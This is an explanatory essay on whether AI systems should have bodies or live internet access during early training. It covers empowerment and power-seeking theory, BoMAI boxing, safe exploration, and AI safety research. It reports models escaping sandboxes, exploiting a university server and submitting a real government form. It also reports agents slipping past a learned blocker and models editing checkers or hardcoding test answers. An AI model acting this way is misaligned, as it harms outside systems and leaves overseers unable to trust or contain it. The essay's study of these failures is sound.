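# Whether AI systems should have a physical body or open world access during early training

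## What a body, open world access and early training mean

Anyone who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide how much access to the world it should have during training. It can study stored data, practise in a simulation, browse the live internet or control a robot, and the choice affects both what it can learn and what damage it can do. The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed this problem in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", which Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* calls the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Turing wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, some means of handling objects and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself,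 and he thought this would pose a serious danger to ordinary citizens.

He still thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, but he ruled it out because it looked too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do with little or no body, using tasks it could learn indoors. He listed games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, and he liked games and cryptography best because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Language models have since learned languages from text, without sense organs or locomotion.

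The report stayed unpublished in Turing's lifetime, and *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats his paper of two years later, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", as its successor. In that paper, Turing (1950) suggested that engineers should program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's. This "child machine" would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He did not repeat the warning about public danger. The missing parts did not worry him much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But he noted that a machine without limbs can obey only orders "of a rather intellectual character". At the end of the paper, he suggested starting either with an abstract activity like chess or by giving the machine the best sense organs money can buy and then teaching it English.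 He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

### Bodies, reach and levels of access

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Researchers disagree about which systems qualify. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, include anything that can perceive its environment, interact with it, learn from it and influence it, such as an intelligent router that adapts to the traffic on a telephone or data network. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, keep the term for systems that learn and act in the physical world. On their account, embodied AI combines hardware with autonomy and reasoning. An ordinary industrial robot lacks the autonomy and reasoning, while a chatbot-based agent has some of the reasoning but no hardware. They also admit that the label is partly marketing. The router definition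 has a practical drawback because it would give almost any program that browses the web a body, making questions about motors hard to separate from questions about networks.

Open world access is separate from embodiment. It means the ability to observe or act on the real world beyond the developer's own machines, through a network or hardware. A virtual robot learning to walk in a physics simulator has a body but no open world access, while the reverse is true of a language model with a live web browser. Only a physical robot working outside a closed laboratory clearly has both.

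Access matters because it affects a system's reach, the set of outcomes in the world that its actions can bring about. Five levels of access are enough to describe most training arrangements.

| Level of access | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Learn from records, without acting | A language model learns to predict stored text |
| A simulated or copied world | Act and see the results, inside software the developer controls | A model browses saved copies of web pages |
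| Read-only live access | Fetch current information from outside, without permission to change anything | A model looks up today's news through a search tool |
| Live access with the power to act | Send, submit, buy, upload or run things on other people's systems | An agent fills in and submits a form on a real website |
| Control of physical hardware | Move objects, including its own body | A robot arm learns to grasp by trial and error on a workbench |

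Systems lower in the table tend to be able to affect more of the world, though there are exceptions. A robot arm bolted to a bench inside a cage can break whatever is on the bench, while an agent that can write to the live internet can affect machines in other countries.

Reading and acting are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Every request for a web page sends text to someone else's computer, which does some work to reply. A badly written server may do much more than its owner intended. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a 2026 evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, read a script on a university's server, found a flaw in it and used the flaw to run commands there. A developer who grants read-only access is therefore relying on both the tool and the sites it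 contacts to keep that access read-only.

Developers give models some access deliberately, such as a web browser, but models can also gain access by accident. To prevent this, developers usually run models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox can fail because developers overlooked an open connection. Search Engine Journal reports that an unreleased Anthropic research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. A model can also find a way out, as when an OpenAI model in training got out through a faulty setting in the system that translates website names into network addresses. A model can therefore have live access despite a company's strict policy, so an argument about what developers should allow has to include what they can enforce.

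### When a model acts

A current language model goes through several stages before customers see it, and in the first, called pretraining, it does nothing that counts as action. It learns to predict recorded text. As it reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual text. If the model gave the true continuation a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty. The prediction is used for nothing else. Paolo and colleagues call this foundational training "essentially static", since engineers compile the data beforehand and nothing the model does changes what it will read next.

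In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries actions, and training adjusts it toward those that score well. Turing wrote in 1950 that events shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward should become more likely, which is still a serviceable description. He had tried the method on his own child machine and taught it a few things, but by means he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In modern notation, a policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + …].

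Turing also saw that reward and punishment alone are not enough to teach a machine. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment is a yes-or-no signal, and n of them give the pupil at most n bits of information. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and take a blow for each wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. Pretraining now meets much of this need, because it lets a language model read instructions before it receives its first reward.

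What a model can affect during reinforcement learning depends on the tasks. If the task is a mathematics problem, the model writes an answer, which affects only the program that marks it. If the task is to book a flight or repair a piece of software, the model needs a browser or a place to run code, and it can affect whatever those tools connect to. The choice among levels of access starts to matter for a language model when its tasks require such tools.

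The model keeps acting during evaluation, when testers set it tasks and record what it does, and after release, when customers connect it to their own files, accounts and browsers. Evaluation ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights, but its actions are still real. The stages overlap, since developers test partly trained models and staff use models inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers conduct on real websites in both of those settings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development differs from the product because it may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, which is intended to make it behave as people want. It may still be nearly as capable as the product. Most models in development will eventually get live access, so for them the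 dispute is about timing.

### Two meanings of "early"

For a robot that learns from scratch, early training is the first hours of movement. Its weights start out random, so its motor commands are more or less random too. It flails, falls and knocks things over, and those failures are the data it learns from. Turing thought it probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine, because random search often finds a satisfactory form of behaviour sooner than systematic search does. Random search in a simulator uses only computing time, but on hardware every random choice moves something, so the robot's clumsiness is a hazard.

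"Early training" describes a very different condition in a language model. The earliest part of its training is pretraining, when it does not act and can hardly hurt anyone, so "early" can only sensibly mean the period after the model begins to act and before its developers have finished training it and checking its behaviour. By the time it first uses a tool, it has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, very likely including a good deal about how computers work and how people break into them. Its developers do not yet have assurance about what it will do with that knowledge. Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" applies rather well here.

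Many newer robots fall somewhere in between. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which treat robot control as another prediction problem over images and words. A robot that runs on such a model may recognize a glass of milk before it has ever lifted one. A rule about "early training" would therefore have to specify whether it means early in learning about the world or early in learning to control a body.

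### What people claim

The case for restriction has three versions, which differ in strength. The mildest is that, other things being equal, a system that can change live websites or drive a motor can do more harm than one that cannot. Perlo and colleagues write that embodied systems can more easily cause immediate physical damage than completely virtual ones. This added risk does not by itself determine what the policy should be, since people accept the risks of cars and ladders for their benefits.

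A more demanding version holds that access should wait until someone has shown the system to be safe. OpenAI adopted roughly this position in October 2026. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training and will wait to broaden access until its safeguards justify it. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) lists the reasons as the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure, all of which could improve. This position depends heavily on what counts as showing safety. OpenAI relies on safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a training run can go ahead securely, and these now include attacks on its own sandbox by its most cyber-capable models. The attacks test whether the sandbox can contain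 a model, but they provide much less evidence about how the model would behave outside it. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for embodied systems, but their proposal concerns deployment, and a robot can injure someone in a laboratory long before then.

The strongest version of this view is that some systems should never have access, whatever tests they pass. It descends from "boxing", an older proposal to confine an advanced AI to a sealed computer, best known from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a box which blocks all influence is safe but useless, and that even a single human go-between gives the AI a way to act in the world. But the same text also offers the best reason for a permanent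 ban. It compares people trying to verify an invention by a far more intelligent machine to someone studying alien technology whose makers wanted to trick them. If the comparison is right, no test could show that giving such a machine access is safe. This argument covers only systems well beyond human ability, so it doesn't justify a permanent ban on a warehouse robot.

The most ambitious claim made for access is that systems need it to understand anything. Paolo and colleagues hold that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand. This is one side of a long dispute over grounding, the connection between a system's internal states and the things they are about. They also argue that alignment would become more natural, since people already know how to guide children and train pets, and setting goals is simpler than editing vast collections of data.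 If so, keeping a system away from the world could make it less safe. They support the claim about alignment mostly by analogy, and they concede that such agents would still need oversight. They also expect developers to shift their effort from data to simulators, so their argument for embodiment does not require a physical body from the start of training.

The objection to waiting is that the substitutes are inadequate and expensive. Perlo and colleagues note that models trained purely in virtual simulations persistently fail to act as intended in the physical world, and they count this gap as a source of accidents. Long training in simulation may delay an accident until more people are nearby. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the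 added security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on Lowyat.NET. OpenAI's less drastic approach is to have its models learn to browse and use applications on a stored copy of the web. ETV Bharat reports that the company believes training and most testing do not need the live internet, though OpenAI was assessing its own method within weeks of resuming training under it.

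The most obvious objection to a permanent ban is that people build these systems to affect the world. Perlo and colleagues, who want tighter rules, also point out that autonomous cars already help people with impaired mobility get around, and that robots could fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations decline. A ban would give up such benefits from any system it covered. It would also have to bind everyone to address the competitive worry, described in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, that a company holding back its own AI would leave the future to a more reckless rival.

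## How access widens the outcomes a system can bring about

Both sides accept that access widens the range of outcomes a system can bring about, but they disagree about what follows from that. Quantifying this range makes the disagreement easier to examine.

### Counting outcomes in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over what it senses. They treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message that comes back. Suppose the agent performs a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and then reads its sensor, S. The mutual information I(Aⁿ; S) is the number of bits that the reading gives, on average, about which actions the agent took. This depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so Klyubin and his co-authors take the largest value over every possible set of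 probabilities p(aⁿ):

empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S)

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world, a given sequence of actions always produces the same reading, so no uncertainty remains. The uncertainty beforehand is greatest when the agent makes all the distinguishable readings it can produce equally likely, so with N such readings the capacity is log₂ N bits. An agent that can reach 4 distinguishable states therefore has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach 1,024 has 10. If chance settles the outcome whatever the agent does, the agent's empowerment is zero.

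Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that moves around a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough bearing to the source, so its empowerment could not exceed 4 bits. An evolutionary search chose the agent's set of moves, none of which could shift it more than 4 cells horizontally or vertically. With four moves, an agent that started at the centre or 10 cells from it had the full 4 bits. One that started 20 cells away had only 2.81 bits, equivalent to about 7 readings, because it could not reach the far side of the source in four moves. With the same grid and sensor, allowing longer jumps gave the agent 4 bits at all six starting places the researchers tried.

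Empowerment is an incomplete measure of danger because it counts possible outcomes without weighing how harmful they are. A program that can only open a dam's gates or leave them shut has 1 bit of empowerment, even though it could do far more harm than a program that can set a screen to any of 1,024 colours, which has 10 bits.

Empowerment also leaves out effects the agent cannot perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but has no sensor that registers where the box is. Someone standing nearby would still count the box as within the robot's reach. A language model that could send messages to outside computers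 but never see a reply might likewise score zero, even if its messages reached thousands of inboxes. Read-only access can raise the score by letting a system see effects it was already having. For safety purposes, then, reach has to include effects that only other people notice.

A system can also be wrong about how much control it has. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the environment responds, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it responds. A model in a sandbox with an overlooked network connection has more control than it believes, at least until it happens to find the connection while trying things out.

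None of this predicts behaviour without some assumption about the agent's goals. Empowerment measures "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does", as Klyubin and colleagues put it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, make the same point even about an agent designed to seek empowerment, which calculates how it could affect the world but need not take any of those actions.

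### Why more options can attract an agent

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to assume as little about goals as possible. They work with finite Markov decision processes, models that specify a finite set of states, the actions available to an agent in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to other states. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy yields more total discounted reward.

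They begin by counting the agent's options. For each policy, they record how often the agent would visit each state, giving later visits less weight. The set of these records from a given starting state represents what the agent can do from there. If nothing can follow shutdown, it offers only one record, because every policy leads to the agent staying there forever. A state from which the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state offers several.

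They then define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent starting in state s could get under a given reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment partly because empowerment depends on a chosen number of steps, n. In one of their small examples,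 empowerment alternates between odd and even n and never converges.

The central step in the argument is to swap rewards between states. Suppose going right gives the agent an equivalent of every option it would have by going left, plus others. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts produces a reward function that makes right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the rearrangements of a given reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. The theorem uses "most" in this sense, which requires no assumption about which goals are common.

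For example, an agent might stand in a room with 2 possible end states and a door that leads to 8 more. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and delay doesn't reduce it. Each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is an 80% chance that the best one is beyond the door. Similarly, if the ten rewards are fixed and unequal, 80% of the ways to assign them to the end states put the largest beyond the door. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's best attainable reward averages 2/3 without the door and 10/11 with it. The door also raises the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to about 3.3 bits.

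Without the door, no assignment of rewards gives the agent a reason to leave, because no action leads to the outer states, however valuable they are. A door with a weak lock still counts as a door because some action opens it. An overlooked flaw in a sandbox counts as a door for the same reason.

Access to the outside also matters less when getting there takes time and the agent can quickly find what it needs inside. Suppose the delay reduces every outside reward to a fraction d of its size. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent does better outside in 0.8 × d² of cases, which is about 65% when d is 0.9 and 20% when d is 0.5. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to higher POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the other route reaches most of the same places sooner.

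When the agent is perfectly patient and maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, the theorem covers many more environments. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment allows more long-run patterns of behaviour. Shutdown allows only one, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, most of which look nothing like the game's own score. Preferring to keep options open can also make an agent careful. In a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it rules out some futures.

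### Trained systems and random rewards

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that advanced AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also note that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

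The gap between learned and optimal policies can be enormous. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can choose from 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions, only two of which lead anywhere new. An optimal policy uses those two when they lead to more reward, but an agent learning by trial would practically never find them. The paper therefore defines a version of POWER relative to the best policy the agent knows. In this example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this measure is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent can navigate to three of the five end states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. So as a system learns, the same access lets it bring about more outcomes.

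But the door example does not depend on the agent being optimal. Suppose the agent cannot compare all ten end states, so it looks at three at random and takes the best. It still finishes outside 8 times out of 10, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes inner states from outer ones. An agent that picked one end state blindly would do the same. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's 2022 sequel builds on this observation and covers many decision procedures that fall well short of optimal. Their condition is that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another.

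The example's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are drawn at random, which fits trained systems badly because developers do not choose rewards that way. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. Nearly all the states beyond the door then earn the same as their counterparts inside, so the model gains nothing by leaving unless something outside helps it score, such as an answer key on a server or extra computing power for a hard enough problem. Such a model's incentive to leave depends on a few particular outcomes much more than on how many outcomes lie beyond the door.

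The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues this objection most forcefully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents are therefore likely to pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

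Thorstad also objects to counting states. In the theorem, agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, in the example of the room with a door, adding 30 harmless end states to the room reduces the share of cases in which the best one lies outside from 80% to 20%. Either this is an absurdly easy way to make an agent safer, or a sophisticated agent would treat the 30 additions as more or less the same state. Thorstad leans toward the second answer, and if he is right, the number of states alone is not good evidence of how an agent will behave.

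His remaining argument is that training, like upbringing, does not choose values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to becoming one. As evidence that language models learn something about human values, he reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected a suggestion that it give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence about agents, because judging a hypothetical plan is different from choosing actions under pressure to score well. For example, the model that ran commands on a university's server in 2026 could very likely have explained why people should not do that.

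Thorstad's objections are a good reason not to read "8 out of 10" as a forecast, but they weaken the case for caution about live access much less. He mainly disputes the claim that agents will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks the theorem gives little support even to the premise that they would try. He reports an argument by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with. A developer deciding whether to connect a half-trained model to the internet also has to consider smaller harms, such as the model breaking into a server to finish a task, which it could do without seeking power over humanity.

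Turner later decided that optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment. A system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward, or anything resembling it. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence unless someone prompted them toward a large-scale task. He still worried about people using extra software to turn models into agents and then instructing them to complete large projects. On that view, the goals to examine are the ones people assign, and many large projects give an agent a use for outside resources.

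### A room that removes the incentive

Designers can leave an agent a route to the outside world but change what it gains by using it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer with no outside connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining steps earn a reward of 0. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps this rule.

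BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the total reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then every reward for that episode is fixed. A plan to gain power outside therefore cannot raise the total and can easily lower it. In an episode of ten steps worth up to 1 point each, an agent that persuaded the operator to leave after the fourth step would give up as much as 6 points. In the door example, BoMAI may still eventually influence which of the eight outer states comes about, but none of them adds to its score.

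This argument assumes that BoMAI understands its situation, which it has to learn from experience. The reward the operator types is stored in a memory cell, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a world model in which the reward is the number in that cell would fit past experience as well as one in which the reward is the operator's judgement. An agent that adopted the wrong model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampered with the cell. To discourage this, Cohen and colleagues give less initial credence to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra units of memory cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. They expect models that track the outside world during an episode to need more memory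 than models that treat it as frozen, so a harsh enough penalty should eliminate the models that track it.

The proof needs several assumptions. First, the true environment must be among the models that BoMAI considers from the start, which in practice means simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives. Its designers acknowledge that nobody can run such an algorithm. Second, every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous feature must use more memory than the true one. The designers' evidence for this is that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better-performing game-playing agents on a public leaderboard, which is suggestive at best. Finally, the room must block every route by which information could travel, and the computer must be free of tampering.

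The guarantee also applies only in the limit. As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI will eventually settle on harmless models and stay with them approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't specify when this will happen. It therefore offers little assurance about early training, when BoMAI's model of the world is least accurate and safety depends on the seal on the room alone.

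Even if the room is perfectly sealed, information can leave it through the operator. A reply of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry up to 6,000 bits, and the operator remembers at least some of it on leaving. Cohen and colleagues intend this, because the groundbreaking cancer research they imagine BoMAI proposing would be worthless if it stayed in the room. They concede that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider such deception dangerous, because people can notice the failure and adjust the system. That seems too relaxed for a drug recipe or a piece of software that thousands of people use before anyone finds the fault, since the text could hurt them even though BoMAI has no motive to harm them.

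The argument for BoMAI depends on the outside world staying out of reach until the scores are final, and live internet access during training breaks that condition. A model with a browser can change something on an outside computer, see the result and use it to earn a higher score, all within one episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has episodes and scores, but those alone are not enough for the argument to apply. An offline copy of the web preserves more of the separation between the model and the outside world, provided it really is offline.

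### Reach and inclination

All this work distinguishes between a system's reach, which is the set of outcomes it can bring about, and its inclination, which is its tendency to choose some of those outcomes over others. Access by itself changes only the reach. The worst case is the most harmful outcome within reach, so adding outcomes can make the worst case more harmful or leave it unchanged, but can never make it less harmful. This is true whatever the system's goals and however well it behaves.

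The likelihood of harm does not follow this rule, because it also depends on how the system chooses. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of damaging something during a task in a sandbox. With live access, that chance might rise if the model has learned to score by any method that works, or fall if it has learned to respect limits and can now look up the correct instructions instead of guessing. The theorems cannot determine which will happen, because they describe arbitrary rewards, and the outcome depends on the habits that a particular course of training has produced.

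Developers can study a system's reach by inspecting its connections, permissions and network settings, though they sometimes miss one. They have to infer its inclinations from how it behaves in the situations they thought to test, and they have few such observations for a model that has only just begun to act.

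## Why the stage of training matters

Developers can test a finished model knowing that customers will get the same system, because its weights no longer change. A model in training changes with every update, so a reassuring test result may apply to a version that no longer exists. During training, the model also has to try a great many actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which describes an open project for training agents, analyzes roughly 64,000 complete attempts at tasks, each of which can involve many separate actions.

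Over millions of training steps, developers have to expect rare events. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a stranger's files at each step, and training lasts ten million steps. The expected number of deletions is 10⁷ × 10⁻⁶ = 10. The chance of no deletions is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power of 10⁷, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. For a 99% chance of no deletions, the developer would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in a billion.

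This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from step to step, which is unlikely in training. If deleting files raises the score, the model will do it more often after the first time and the total could far exceed ten, whereas the total could be smaller if deletion lowers the score. But the model can't learn anything about deletion from the score until it has deleted something, so any earlier caution has to come from what it has already learned.

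### Safe exploration

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial without causing serious harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls it arguably the most studied problem on its list. An agent explores when it takes actions that do not look best on current information but help it learn about its surroundings. Common methods are to pick some actions at random or to assume that anything untried will turn out well, and neither tries to avoid danger. In an Atari game this loses the agent some points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. A little prior knowledge helps a lot, however. In the paper's example, it is enough to tell someone who wants to learn about tigers that buying a book is safer than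 buying a tiger.

Engineers can often program safeguards against known dangers. For example, they can make a helicopter override its learning system and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they can list everything that might go wrong, but they could hardly do so for an agent that runs a power grid or browses the web.

A more general answer is to constrain the objective. The agent then looks for the highest expected reward among policies that keep the probability of disaster below a limit δ:

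maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to P(disaster) ≤ δ

Related methods optimize the worst case or penalize variable results. Limiting P(disaster) to δ per attempt still permits some disasters. If δ is one in 10,000, a million attempts may include 100 of them. The agent also has to estimate P(disaster), and it has very little evidence for that estimate at the start of training.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to eliminate disasters by having a human overseer block them. The overseer watched an agent learn an Atari game, slowed down enough for a person to keep up. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

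Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. In Pong it was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

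An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed late in training. A player who dies at the right moment in the game repeats part of the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the position looked so different from its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without an overseer. A safeguard that works early in training can therefore fail later, when the learner has had more time to find its weaknesses.

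Penalties without blocking did not eliminate catastrophes either. In Pong, the researchers attributed this to the agent forgetting how bad catastrophes were, so that it had to cause one every so often to relearn. The agent attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode while training continued. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers stopped its learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. Removing the randomness while learning continued did not help, so continued learning was itself a source of danger for this agent.

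Human blocking takes a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Collecting examples takes longer from a well-behaved agent because it causes catastrophes less often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, ρ rose to around 100,000, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge, which agents explore much more slowly, would take at least a year of human time.

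An agent can learn from logs or demonstrations of a task without trial and error, so nothing it does during training affects the world. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, consider this ideal for areas such as healthcare and industrial control, but they warn that the agent may behave unpredictably if real conditions differ even slightly from the records. Saunders and colleagues similarly worried that when an agent imitates people, small departures from the demonstration can be unsafe, and later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

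Newer work automates more of the supervision than the proposals of 2016 and 2017 did. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training robots in which a second agent learns when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human as backup. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models received simple warnings of danger and worked out rules for safe conduct by reflecting on their experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of zero warnings in all five test environments, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in four. Reflecting on reward alone could make behavior less safe. In an environment called Boat Race, the model took a safe route by default, but after reflection it found a way to cheat for a higher score.

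These methods still need some mistakes or near misses to learn from, so practical guides recommend keeping web-browsing agents off live systems entirely while they explore. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this non-negotiable because an agent exploring near a real delete button might press it thousands of times overnight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice about databases and financial services.

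### Habits that carry over

The effects of exploration can also outlast training. A model that earns a reward by getting around a restriction becomes more likely to do so again, perhaps in situations its developers never considered. The best evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the files that defined the problem and checked the answer. They first trained the models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. Several models that had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat after both stages. One of them, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating more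 than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests the model could see, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. In the puzzle the models had learned to disable the check, but on HumanEval they wrote programs that just returned the expected answers. They had apparently become more willing to exploit the score in general. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated in the puzzle even after training on the tainted examples.

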